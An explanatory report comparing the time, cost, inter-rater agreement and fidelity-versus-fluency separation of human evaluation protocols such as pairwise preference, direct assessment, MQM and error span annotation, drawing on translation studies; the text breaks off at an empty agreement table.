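# The annotation cost of multi-scale and error-span rating compared with pairwise preference labels

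## What each protocol asks of the rater and how its cost is counted

Developers of systems that translate text, answer questions or clean up recorded speech depend on people to judge the output. The cheapest judgment in wide use is the pairwise preference label, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs for the same input, sometimes with the option to call a tie or note how much better one is. More elaborate procedures ask the rater to score several qualities separately, or to mark each mistake and grade its severity. These take more time and often require raters with rarer skills, but some of them separate fidelity (how well an output preserves the content of its source or reference) from how clean or fluent the output seems. Procedures whose labels make this separation are fidelity-separating protocols.

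Developers collect pairwise labels in bulk to train reward models. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train or select other outputs. The usual recipe, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, is logistic regression on differences in score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ for the input $x$ is

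$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a large gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps count, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Nor does a rater ever have to decide whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, which is a good part of the format's appeal.

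A pairwise label does not record why the rater chose the winner. Suppose a rater values an output at $aF + bP$, with $F$ for fidelity and $P$ for polish. The winner then depends on $a\,\Delta F + b\,\Delta P$, the weighted sum of the differences in fidelity and polish. An output that wins because it is more faithful gets the same label as one that wins only because it is more polished. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the same problem for chatbot answers, where a single comparison combines helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity.

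An overall rating can give little weight to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate language-model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while a separate group marked which of ten error types each output contained. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusal to answer had the largest weight, and factual errors and inconsistency with the information in the request had much smaller weights. These raters scored outputs individually rather than choosing between two, but both tasks require combining all criteria into one judgment.

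When the researchers used hidden instructions to make some outputs more assertive, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in them, judged against the researchers' own careful annotation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that in pairwise labeling, a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and reports two cases in which a user picked the option with the most mistakes, which shows only that this happens.

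Translation shows the conflict between accuracy and naturalness more clearly. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" tells the reader that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but drops that fact, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) give this example in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, where they argue that no single metric can be optimised to yield a system both accurate and perfectly natural. Their proof concerns a system's output as a whole and assumes that the standard of natural English does not depend on the language being translated. Among weak systems, accuracy and naturalness tend to improve together, so an overall preference is a fair proxy for either. Close to the best achievable trade-off, one tends to improve at the other's expense. As systems get better, a developer can therefore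 infer less about accuracy from an overall preference.

### The steps a rater performs

**Pairwise choice.** Translation researchers call their version of this protocol side-by-side relative ranking. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the rater reads the source and two translations of it, with the surrounding document available, and picks one of five answers: the first is much better, the first is better, they are about the same, the second is better, or the second is much better. The rater marks no errors. For chatbot answers, the prompt takes the place of the source, but it often contains little that an answer must preserve. For example, if a user asks for a pleasant town to visit, the rater has nothing in the prompt to check the reply against.

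Some projects ask raters for more than a choice between responses. In MultiPref, a preference dataset, the labels also include the strength of the preference, categories and a written justification, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that these lengthen response times. A time reported for "a preference label" may therefore include more than making the choice.

In **direct assessment (DA)**, the rater gives one output a score from 0 to 100 and marks no errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions used in 2020 at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. For translations out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source. For translations into English, crowdworkers compared it with a human reference translation, so they did not need to know the source language.

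DA has only a weak claim to be a fidelity score, even though WMT adopted it with a focus on adequacy, the translation field's word for preservation of meaning. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that DA leans towards fluency. Since 2022 WMT has also combined DA with the level descriptions of another scale, the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), which describe meaning and grammar together. Level 4 out of 6 in SQM stands for most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes, so a translation with perfect meaning and terrible grammar doesn't clearly fit any level.

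**P.835** is a listening test from the ITU-T, the telecommunications standards body, for systems that remove noise from speech. The rater gives three scores from 1 to 5: speech signal (SIG), from very distorted to not distorted; background noise (BAK), from very intrusive to not noticeable; and overall quality (OVRL), from bad to excellent. In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi and Cutler (2020) had raters listen to the same clip again before each score, with overall quality always last.

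Raters hear each clip without the clean original. The test's "reference conditions" are clips with known amounts of noise and distortion that cover the full range of the scales. For SIG, raters therefore judge how damaged the voice sounds. This separates damage to the speech from leftover noise, the distinction that matters for a noise suppressor, but a rater without the original could not tell that one clear word had replaced another.

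In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater works through a document one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time, with the source and translation in view. The rater highlights each error and assigns it a category and a severity. The main categories in Freitag and colleagues' scheme are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, and locale conventions such as date formats. Accuracy includes mistranslation, omission, addition and untranslated text. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place, and minor if it is noticeable but does not confuse or mislead.

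Some of the annotation rules affect what the labels mean. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. For an omission, they highlight the source words missing from the translation. If one stretch of text contains several errors, they record only the most severe, and if an accuracy error and a fluency error are equally severe, they record the accuracy error. A phrase that is both inaccurate and clumsy is therefore usually labelled only as an accuracy error.

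Error span annotation (ESA) keeps the highlighting and severity ratings but drops the error categories. The rater sees the source and the translation, marks each problem as minor or major, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Raters mark only the translation, so the interface appends the word "[MISSING]" to every translation, and the rater marks that word when the translation omits content from the source. Kocmi and colleagues put the score last so that raters would have the errors in front of them when they set it.

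MQM and ESA also have comparative versions. In side-by-side MQM, the rater sees two translations of the same source and marks the errors in each. In contrastive ESA (cESA), the rater sees several outputs for the same input on one screen.

### From error marks to a number

Error marks need converting before anyone can rank outputs with them. The usual MQM-style score is

$$\text{score} = -5 \times (\text{major errors}) - 1 \times (\text{minor errors})$$

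The weights come from Freitag and colleagues, who tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between stable system rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. Their own version counts penalties upwards from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets the full 25. Kocmi and colleagues later had both error marks and direct scores from the same ESA raters, and found that a major-to-minor ratio of 4.8 to 1 best reproduced the direct scores.

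For translations of the same quality, the total penalty grows with the length of the text. A segment with two major errors scores −10, but if the source and its translation were both repeated, the score would fall to −20. The five-error limit in Freitag and colleagues' scheme caps the penalty, but it also treats six errors like five. Other schemes divide by length. *LQM* (2026) subtracts the penalty per 100 words from a perfect score of 100, so one major error lowers the score by 50 points in a ten-word sentence and by 12.5 in a forty-word one. *XToM* (2025) also describes an MQM calculation with a penalty per word.

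Dividing by length is not obviously an improvement, though. In the ESA data, the raw count of major errors correlated with the raters' own scores at −0.52, while the count divided by length correlated at only −0.37. Raters apparently do not reduce the penalty for an error in proportion to how much correct text surrounds it.

Categories also let a researcher add up the accuracy errors alone to score fidelity. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, the Tohoku system had 1.40 penalty points per segment for accuracy and 0.61 for fluency, while eTranslation had 1.78 and 0.56. A single total would not show that Tohoku was more faithful but slightly less fluent.

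### One invented sentence under four protocols

The following sentence, translations and labels are invented. The German source, "Die Klinik bleibt am Freitag geschlossen, außer für Notfälle", means that the clinic stays closed on Friday except for emergencies.

- Translation A: "The clinic will be closed on Friday."
- Translation B: "The clinic remains on the Friday closed, except for emergencies."

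A reads perfectly but could send a patient with chest pains elsewhere. B has German word order and a stray article, but it omits nothing.

| Protocol | Translation A (fluent, drops a fact) | Translation B (clumsy, faithful) | Is the lost fact visible in the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Better | Worse | No |
| DA | 80 | 70 | No |
| ESA | One major error on "[MISSING]"; score 45 | Two minor errors; score 80 | Yes, as missing content |
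| MQM | One major error, accuracy/omission; −5 | Two minor errors, fluency/grammar; −2 | Yes, with its category and the missing source words |

A more careful rater might well have preferred B, or given A a 40 under DA. Either judgment would have been better, but the label would hardly have been more informative. Someone who later trained a model on "B is better" could not tell whether B won on content or on style. Raters could record that difference in a pairwise format by answering "which is more faithful?" and "which reads better?" separately, but they usually get only one question.

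ESA does well here partly because the error happens to be an omission, which ESA marks separately. In a different example, translation C ends in "except for appointments" and translation D in "except the emergency for cases of". C is false and D is nearly unreadable. A rater could give each of them one major error, because the ESA guidelines define a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or decreases usability. An MQM rater would label C an accuracy error and D a fluency error. ESA therefore only partly separates fidelity from fluency.

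Severity carries some information about fidelity. The error shares that Freitag and colleagues report imply that about 83% of major errors in English–German and 77% in Chinese–English were accuracy errors. But using the number of major errors in ESA labels to measure fidelity would miss minor accuracy errors, which made up 76% of accuracy errors in English–German and 31% in Chinese–English in the same data. These figures come from MQM raters, who used a somewhat different definition of "major", so this measure could do better or worse on real ESA data.

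Raters do not always judge qualities separately, even when the form has a separate box for each. Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these down for relevance, as they should have, but also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge factual truth regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence each answer. They suggest that precise instructions, examples and trained raters could reduce the effect, but all three cost money.

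### Seconds, wages and usable labels

The basic cost of an annotation project is easy to write down:

$$\text{cost} = n \times k \times \frac{t}{3600} \times w + S$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $k$ the raters per item, $t$ the seconds each rater spends on an item, $w$ the hourly wage, and $S$ the cost of training and screening raters. If a hypothetical project pays 30 dollars an hour and has three raters spend 40 seconds each on an item, each item costs 1 dollar before training and screening. This matches the rough estimate of about 1 dollar per segment with three annotators in the MQM guidelines that Freitag and colleagues summarise, though they also describe that cost as highly variable.

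Most of the confusion in published comparisons comes from what counts as an item.

A rater who compares two outputs by scoring them separately does two annotations, while a pairwise choice takes only one. Suppose each separate annotation takes 40 seconds and the choice takes 50 (invented figures). At 90 dollars an hour, the pair costs 2 dollars by separate scoring and 1.25 dollars by choice. At equal wages, the choice is cheaper if it takes less than twice the time of a single annotation. Song and colleagues report time per output even for their side-by-side protocols, so their times can be compared directly.

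The cost advantage of pairwise labels shrinks when an input has more than two outputs. Scoring $m$ outputs separately implies $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so five scores imply ten. In the invented project, the five scores would cost 5 dollars and ten direct choices would cost 12.50 dollars. The ten implied comparisons are less useful than ten direct ones, though, because they all rest on the same five judgments, and one harsh score distorts four of them.

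*Per error span.* This unit is unreliable because the number of spans depends heavily on who marks them. Kocmi and colleagues found that, on the same set of translations, one group of ESA raters marked 0.45 errors per segment and another marked 1.00. The study's MQM raters marked 0.53, and those in the original WMT campaign marked 3.37. At an assumed 40 seconds per segment, each span would take the first ESA group 89 seconds and the second 40. The unit also assigns no value to a correct translation, though "no errors here" is a useful training label.

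The cost per usable training label accounts for paid work that never reaches the model. In the WMT 2020 campaign, quality control left on average only 0.47 ratings per segment for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English. Three ratings that a developer merges into one verdict count as one label. Ties are also hard to use, because the plain Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "about the same", and Song and colleagues report tie rates of 16% to 19% for side-by-side choice. If a project drops a fifth of its labels, each remaining label costs 25% more.

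A rater's hourly wage can affect cost as much as the time spent. Kocmi and colleagues timed ESA as faster than MQM, but they paid the MQM experts twice the hourly rate, a difference that comparing annotation times leaves out. They estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as DA. With wages accounting for a factor of two, that estimate implies that an MQM rater spends about five times as long. The estimate may be right, but they had no timing data for DA and call its speed advantage anecdotal and intuitive, so a budget should not treat the tenfold figure as a measurement.

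The cost of training and screening a rater is spread over all their later work, which favours longer forms. Naderi and Cutler found that P.835, which has three listenings, cost only twice as much as a test with one, because both tests carry the same qualification overhead. If each listening costs the same, the overhead must be about equal to the cost of one listening. An extra question costs least when the rater has already qualified and has the item in front of them.

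### Why agreement figures do not line up

A cheap label that the next rater would contradict is not much of a bargain, so studies usually report inter-annotator agreement, meaning how closely different raters' labels for the same item match. Four statistics recur:

- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level.
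- Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for chance when a fixed number of raters sort items into categories.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings by the pairs of items they put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite order; it runs from −1 to 1.
- Mean absolute error is the average gap between two sets of scores, in the units of the scale.

The simplest problem is that the scales use different units. An average gap of 5 is small on a 0–100 scale but equals one major error on the MQM scale.

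Ties also complicate comparisons of rater agreement. In the WMT data that Kocmi and colleagues reused, 30.8% of MQM annotations contained no errors and therefore shared one score, while only 5.2% of DA scores were 100. Two MQM raters match exactly if neither finds an error, whereas two DA raters with the same opinion may give 87 and 91. Kocmi and colleagues use a variant of Kendall's tau called tau-c, which handles ties and unequal scales better. The older remedy is to sort scores into bins, but the result then depends on bin size and favors protocols whose scores were already coarse.

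Correcting for chance does not remove the difficulty, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often raters use each label. If two raters each call 90% of segments error-free at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. If they used both labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, so 82% would be well above chance.

The raters may also be agreeing about different things. An alpha for pairwise choice measures agreement on which output is better, while an alpha for MQM could measure agreement on the total score, the severity, the category or the exact words highlighted. Raters can match on the total while disagreeing about every error behind it. Song and colleagues reduce each protocol to the same three outcomes (first output better, tie, second output better) before computing alpha. This makes the figures comparable as measures of preference, but it discards the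 categories that MQM raters spent their time on. It also doesn't show whether raters agree about fidelity in particular, and results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that agreement there may be weaker. Across their ten error types, agreement measured by Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, was highest for refusal, at 0.94, and lowest for factuality, at 0.64.

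## Timed comparison of MQM with error span annotation

Most of the evidence on how much more work MQM's extra detail requires comes from one experiment. Kocmi and colleagues had new groups of raters annotate English-to-German translations from WMT 2023 with MQM and with ESA. The translations came from twelve machine systems and one human translator. The experiment used 207 of the campaign's 557 source segments, drawn from 74 documents, for a total of 2,691 translated segments. In this language pair, a segment is a paragraph.

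All 28 raters were native German speakers. Eight bilingual speakers did a first round of error span annotation (ESA), ten translators from another vendor did a second, and ten professionals with MQM experience did the MQM round. The MQM raters earned twice the ESA raters' hourly wage.

The instructions for the two protocols were nearly identical, including the definitions of minor and major errors and the "[MISSING]" word for omissions. MQM raters also categorised each error, while ESA raters gave each segment a score. The difference in time is therefore the time spent categorising minus the time spent scoring. Because different people used the two protocols, it also includes any difference in pace between MQM professionals and ordinary translators.

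### What the timing logs recorded

| How the times are combined | MQM | ESA | Saving as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over all segments, with all raters pooled | 38 s | 29 s | 23% |
| Average of the raters' individual medians | 49 s | 34 s | 32% |

The pooled median gives every segment equal weight, while the average of medians gives every rater equal weight, so one slow rater can shift the average. With ten MQM raters, adding 50 seconds to one rater's median would raise the average by 5 seconds, a third of the 15-second gap between the protocols. There is no strong reason to prefer either figure, and the data don't support an estimate more precise than a range of roughly a quarter to a third.

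Breaks are the main reason to distrust timing logs. Raters stopped work for anywhere from a few minutes to several hours, and the logs don't distinguish a break from time spent on a hard paragraph. If a rater spends 30 seconds on each of 100 segments but takes a two-hour break during one of them, the mean rises to 102 seconds while the median stays at 30.

A median solves that problem because long times have little effect on it, but those include times an employer has to pay for. If ten of the 100 segments were difficult and took five minutes each, and the rest took 30 seconds each, the median would still be 30 seconds, but the average paid time per segment would be 57 seconds. Multiplying the median of 29 seconds by 2,691 segments gives about 22 hours of ESA work, which is probably too low for a budget.

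The medians may also understate the time that categorising errors adds. The MQM raters marked only 0.53 errors per segment on average, so at least 47% of their segments had no marked errors, and the median is close to the time raters spent on those segments. On worse translations, with several errors in each paragraph, the gap between MQM and ESA would probably be wider. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) gives some support for this. It reports a correlation between translation length and annotation time of 0.30 for MQM and 0.19 for ESA, and attributes the difference to the extra work of assigning a type to each error. Kocmi and colleagues also suspect that their MQM raters skipped some minor errors to save time. If so, complete MQM annotation would have taken longer than the recorded times.

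Raters sped up as they worked, by 0.20 seconds with each additional segment for MQM and 0.17 for ESA. Kocmi and colleagues call this effect small, but if the ten MQM raters shared the work evenly, each did about 269 segments, and a steady gain of 0.20 seconds would add up to 54 seconds, more than the median segment took. Either the early segments must have taken much longer than the median, or the gain shrank over time. In both cases, a short project takes more time per segment than a long one.

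### Later timings in other language pairs

Two later studies timed ESA in other language pairs, but neither timed MQM alongside it, so the evidence for the 23 to 32% saving still comes only from English–German. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) had evaluators annotate English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 and compared their times with those of the original WMT raters. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) timed standard ESA on English–Japanese translations as a baseline for its own variant.

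| Source | Language pair | ESA raters | Statistic | Time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues | English–German | Bilingual speakers and translators | Median | 29–34 s |
| Popov and colleagues | English–Russian | Original WMT raters | Median | 34 s |
| Popov and colleagues | English–Russian | In-house evaluators with tested English | Median | 148 s |
| Zouhar and colleagues | English–Japanese | Professional translators | Mean | 151 s |

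The gaps between these times are much larger than the gap between ESA and MQM in German. Some of the spread is easy to explain. The Japanese figure is a mean, so hard segments raise it, and the raters for Japanese marked 2.8 errors per segment, several times as many as the raters for German. The difference between the Russian groups is harder to explain, because both followed the ESA protocol in a nearly identical setup. Popov and colleagues consider medians of 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM too short for a thorough check, particularly when the remaining errors are subtle.

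In the contrastive ESA study, the variant of ESA with one translation on the screen took 167 seconds per segment in a small campaign and 78 in a larger one. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters and the selection of translation systems. A developer planning a budget can reasonably use the ratio between MQM and ESA from the German experiment, but should time a pilot with the project's own raters to estimate the seconds per segment.

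ESA has since been used well beyond the language pair in which Kocmi and colleagues measured the saving. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses ESA data from WMT 2025 that cover 14 language pairs and five domains. Kocmi and colleagues thought other languages were unlikely to give vastly different results, and expected the most difficulty with Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which do not put spaces between words.

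### From seconds to money

The gap between the protocols is much larger when wages are included. Suppose ESA raters earn 30 dollars an hour and MQM professionals earn 60. An ESA segment then costs 24 cents and an MQM segment 63 cents on the pooled medians, or 28 and 82 cents on the averages of medians. At these wages, MQM is 2.6 to 2.9 times as expensive. The doubled wage contributes more to this difference than the extra annotation time, which raises the cost by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4.

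*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the removal of error categories as ESA's main cost-saving difference, and mentions non-expert raters only as something Kocmi and colleagues claim ESA permits. On the German figures, however, using non-expert raters saves more than removing the categories. A team that hires MQM professionals for ESA work therefore gets only the smaller saving. Whether it can safely hire cheaper raters depends on the quality of their labels.

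The measured times also provide a check on the untimed estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as DA. If MQM takes 38 to 49 seconds per paragraph at twice the DA pay rate, a tenfold difference in cost requires a DA rater to finish a paragraph in about 8 to 10 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a rater could read forty words of source and translation combined in ten seconds, with no time left to think about the score. That is possible for short paragraphs, but DA raters would have to skim long ones.

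The estimate also compares single annotations. DA scores vary a lot, as Kocmi and colleagues note, so a project has to collect more of them. If the project needed three DA scores to match the reliability of one MQM annotation, a tenfold price difference would shrink to a little over threefold.

### Agreement between raters

Two months after the first round, Kocmi and colleagues asked raters to annotate the same documents again, which let them measure how well each rater's two sets of annotations agreed. They also compared different groups. In the table below, Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and error recall is the share of segments marked with an error in one annotation that were also marked with one in the other.

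| Measure | Different raters: ESA | Different raters: MQM | Same rater: ESA | Same rater: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.254 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.482 | 0.281 | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Error recall | 66.6% | 40.1% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Recall of major errors | 84.8% | 62.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

ESA's apparently decisive lead in agreement between different raters rests on an uneven comparison. The two ESA groups used the same interface in the same study. For MQM, Kocmi and colleagues compared their own raters with those of the original WMT campaign, who used different software, saw the translations in a different order and marked about seven times as many errors. Two ESA groups that differed this much would presumably also have agreed less. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven.

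Riley and colleagues provide a cleaner baseline for MQM. Their raters, professional translators who regularly do MQM work, all used the same interface to annotate WMT 2023 news translations. For each pair of translations of a segment, the researchers checked whether two raters' scores implied the same preference or tie. Agreement averaged 0.572 for English–German and 0.526 for Chinese–English. These figures use a different statistic and have no ESA counterpart, so they don't show which protocol gives better agreement. But they suggest that the 0.116 reflects the mismatch between two campaigns as well as any weakness in MQM.

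By Kendall's tau, MQM raters agreed with themselves better than ESA raters did, at 0.207 against 0.149. This contradicts the summary by Kocmi and colleagues, who write that all of ESA's scores are higher than MQM's and conclude that ESA has higher agreement both within and between raters. ESA is ahead on Pearson's correlation and on recall, with almost no difference on major errors. The two correlations can favor different methods because Kendall's depends only on the order of the scores, while a few very bad segments can dominate Pearson's.

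In three of the four comparisons (both correlations for ESA, and Pearson's for MQM), raters' agreement with their own earlier scores was lower than agreement between groups, although one would expect it to be higher. The agreement figures also come without margins of error. They support only the conclusion that ESA agreed at least about as well as MQM in this study, and it would be unwise to choose a protocol based on them.

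### Attention checks and system rankings

To check whether raters were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so that a sentence might read "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw both the original translation and the damaged one in the same batch of 100 segments.

| What the rater did | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original a better score than the damaged version | 86% | 78% |
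| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 70% |
| Marked the damaged words themselves | 56% | 76% |

ESA raters were better than MQM raters at lowering the score for damaged translations, but they left the damaged words unmarked more often (44% of the time, against 24%). An MQM score comes entirely from the marks, so a problem has to be marked to count, whereas ESA raters can just move the slider. Kocmi and colleagues consider the missing marks less important for this reason, and they are right for ranking systems. The missing marks matter more for fidelity, because the slider combines meaning and grammar in one number and only the marks could show a developer what went wrong.

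Random words break a sentence's grammar as well as its meaning, so these checks catch inattentive raters but do not measure how well raters notice fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether each protocol ranked the translation systems correctly, using the original WMT campaign's MQM scores as the standard. Thirteen sets of translations make 78 pairs, and pairwise accuracy is the share that a protocol puts in the same order as the standard. ESA and the new MQM round both reached 94.9%, or 74 of the 78 pairs, and DA did clearly worse. When the researchers calculated ESA scores from the error marks instead of the slider, accuracy fell below 94.9%, as one might expect from the attention checks.

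A second test, which used no standard, measured how closely the ranking from a small part of a protocol's data matched the ranking from all of its data. ESA did best among the runs that Kocmi and colleagues consider comparable, so a project that only needs to rank systems could manage with fewer ESA annotations. However, the test assumes that each protocol is unbiased about what it measures, and raters who consistently preferred fluent translations would also do well on it.

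The results were much weaker for individual segments. Kendall's tau with the WMT campaign's MQM scores was 0.227 and 0.250 for the two ESA rounds, 0.209 for DA and 0.189 for the new MQM round. Averaging over more than 150 segments per system removes most of the noise, so a protocol can rank systems almost perfectly even when its scores for single paragraphs are unreliable. A reward model trains on labels for single outputs, so the 94.9% is weak evidence of how good ESA labels would be for that purpose.

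### What the missing categories would have told

Kocmi and colleagues accept that ESA gives no breakdown by error type. They say it is meant for evaluation, not diagnosis, and that someone can sort the marked errors into categories afterwards.

MQM's error categories can, however, help diagnose whether a system is weaker in adequacy or fluency. Flamich and colleagues had divided the categories between these two qualities, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) used that division to give each translation system two separate scores. In the English–German data from WMT 2023, the campaign from which Kocmi and colleagues took their translations, the system with the better adequacy score had the worse fluency score in 17 of 66 pairs, or 26%. Across five such datasets, the figure ranged from 26% to 33%. For each of those pairs, an ESA score would rank one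 system higher without showing that the other was better on one of the two qualities.

Error categories can also reveal a weakness in translations that are excellent overall. In the English–German data from WMT 2020, Freitag and colleagues found that human translations had about a third of the total penalty of machine translations, but more than twice the penalty for additions (0.067 points per segment against 0.025). They suggest that human translators may improve fluency by adding words that the source does not support. An ESA rater could mark those words as errors, but the marks would not show whether the problem was an addition or a clumsy phrase.

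ESA records omissions separately, and its raters took them seriously. The number of omissions marked correlated with the final score at −0.45, compared with −0.20 for minor errors.

Classifying the errors afterwards would recover some of the rest. A second rater would have few marks to classify, since there are only between 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment. But the second rater would have to read both the source and the translation, and could only classify errors that the first rater had marked. Judging by the attention checks, the first rater would probably have missed many.

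MQM categories are not very stable either. When the MQM raters repeated their work after two months, 29.3% of error marks overlapped with an earlier mark, and 18.9% overlapped and had the same category, so raters gave the same category to about two thirds of the errors they found again. Between the two MQM campaigns, only about half of the overlapping errors had the same category. MQM labels give buyers useful information about fidelity, but a single rater's choice of category is a noisy measure of it.

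### Whether direct assessment leans towards fluency

Kocmi and colleagues call DA "much more skewed towards fluency", and their own comparison contains a result that seems to bear this out.

WMT groups systems into clusters, so that systems in different clusters have significantly different scores. The human reference translation was alone in the top cluster under the WMT campaign's MQM scores, but in the second cluster under the DA scores. Kocmi and colleagues note that 60% of the errors MQM raters marked in the human reference concerned fluency or style, and suggest that DA raters penalized such errors more heavily. Their argument assumes that the human reference was the best translation.

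Other evidence fits this explanation poorly. In the 2020 data that Freitag and colleagues re-annotated, one of the German references was a deliberate paraphrase, with synonyms and altered sentence structure. WMT's raters, scoring from 0 to 100, ranked it last of ten. Professional translators scoring from 0 to 6, also without marking errors, ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, as did MQM raters. Professionals could therefore recognise a good human translation with a single score. Freitag and colleagues attribute the low ranking to a preference for literal translations that are easy to rate, which is hardly a preference for fluency. Popov and colleagues' expert annotations also suggest that the best machine systems may have surpassed human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. If that holds more generally, a protocol that favours fluency should rank human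 translations higher.

The original evidence for the leaning is also thin. Kocmi and colleagues cite only *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), a pilot survey of how far people trust machine translation. Its 89 participants each read five translations and rated their trust before and after seeing a human translation of the same text. The three groups differed only in the fourth translation, which was either good, clumsy but adequate, or fluent but wrong in meaning. Trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 in the group that saw the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 in the group that saw the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw the good one.

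The result concerns trust, not DA scores. The study used only one example of each kind of error, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants in the misled group realised, on seeing the human translation, that the first translation had been wrong. They infer from their own results, and from earlier findings that adequacy and fluency ratings correlate strongly, that WMT's adequacy score should perhaps be treated as a measure of overall quality.

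Some of the apparent leaning towards fluency may come from using MQM as the standard of comparison. Shayegh and colleagues found that total MQM scores ranked pairs of systems the same way as the adequacy part alone in 96% of cases on average, but the same way as the fluency part in only 76%. Compared with a measure that leans towards accuracy, a balanced score would appear to lean towards fluency. Shayegh and colleagues excluded DA data when they trained automatic metrics to measure either adequacy or fluency, because DA does not clearly distinguish the two.

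## Timed comparisons of side-by-side choice with error marking

Raters mark errors under both MQM and ESA, so the time difference between the two protocols does not show how long the marking itself takes. To measure that, Song and colleagues had professional translators who regularly do MQM work judge news translations from WMT 2023 in three formats: ordinary MQM, side-by-side MQM, and relative ranking, in which they chose between two translations without marking anything.

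Eight translators judged 377 Chinese–English segments, and ten others judged 104 English–German segments, which were more than twice as long. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so a slow or lenient rater affected every format.

For each language pair, the researchers picked five pairs of systems. The two systems in each pair did not differ significantly in quality on an automatic metric, so raters faced mostly close decisions. Raters would probably need less time per choice in a reward-model project that also pairs good outputs with obviously bad ones.

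### From time per output to time per pair

Per output, side-by-side MQM took about 20% more time than ordinary MQM, and relative ranking took about 60% less. A preference label requires two outputs, so the time per label is twice the time per output. In the table, 1 represents the time for one ordinary MQM annotation.

| Format | Time per output | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, each translation separately | 1.0 | 2.0 |
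| Side-by-side MQM | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Relative ranking | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Comparing two translations by marking their errors takes 2.5 times as long as choosing between them if the rater sees them separately, and 3 times as long if the rater sees them together.

This conversion depends on "per output" meaning "per translation". If Song and colleagues meant the time for a whole screen with two translations, a choice would take only 0.4 times as long as an MQM annotation of one translation. Marking both translations separately would then take 5 times as long as a choice, and marking them side by side would still take 3 times as long. The first reading is more plausible, because the researchers attribute the extra 20% to the effort of comparing two translations. An increase of only 20% would be surprisingly small if it also covered marking a second translation.

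The timing evidence is limited either way. It consists of two rounded percentages for both language pairs together, without the underlying times or an explanation of how the researchers handled breaks. The raters also did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had already seen the translations. Familiarity could have shortened the later work, which would make choosing between translations look faster than it is.

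If an MQM annotation takes 38 to 49 seconds, as in the German timing experiment, a choice would take roughly 30 to 39 seconds, two separate MQM annotations 76 to 98, and side-by-side MQM 91 to 118. At 60 dollars an hour, a choice would cost about 51 to 65 cents and two separate MQM annotations 1.27 to 1.63 dollars.

ESA, which marks errors without categorizing them, took 23 to 32% less time than MQM. Two ESA annotations should therefore take as long as 1.36 to 1.54 MQM annotations, or 1.7 to 1.9 side-by-side choices. If the raters earn the same wage, two ESA annotations would cost less than twice as much as one choice.

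Nobody in this study timed raters making two choices, one about which translation is more faithful and one about which reads better. Two rounds of choosing would take as long as 1.6 MQM annotations. Asking both questions at once should take less time, because the rater reads the source and the translations only once. If raters can keep the two questions apart, this would take less time than MQM in either format.

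### Agreement and consistency

Song and colleagues measured agreement on the preferred translation with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Language pair | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Relative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
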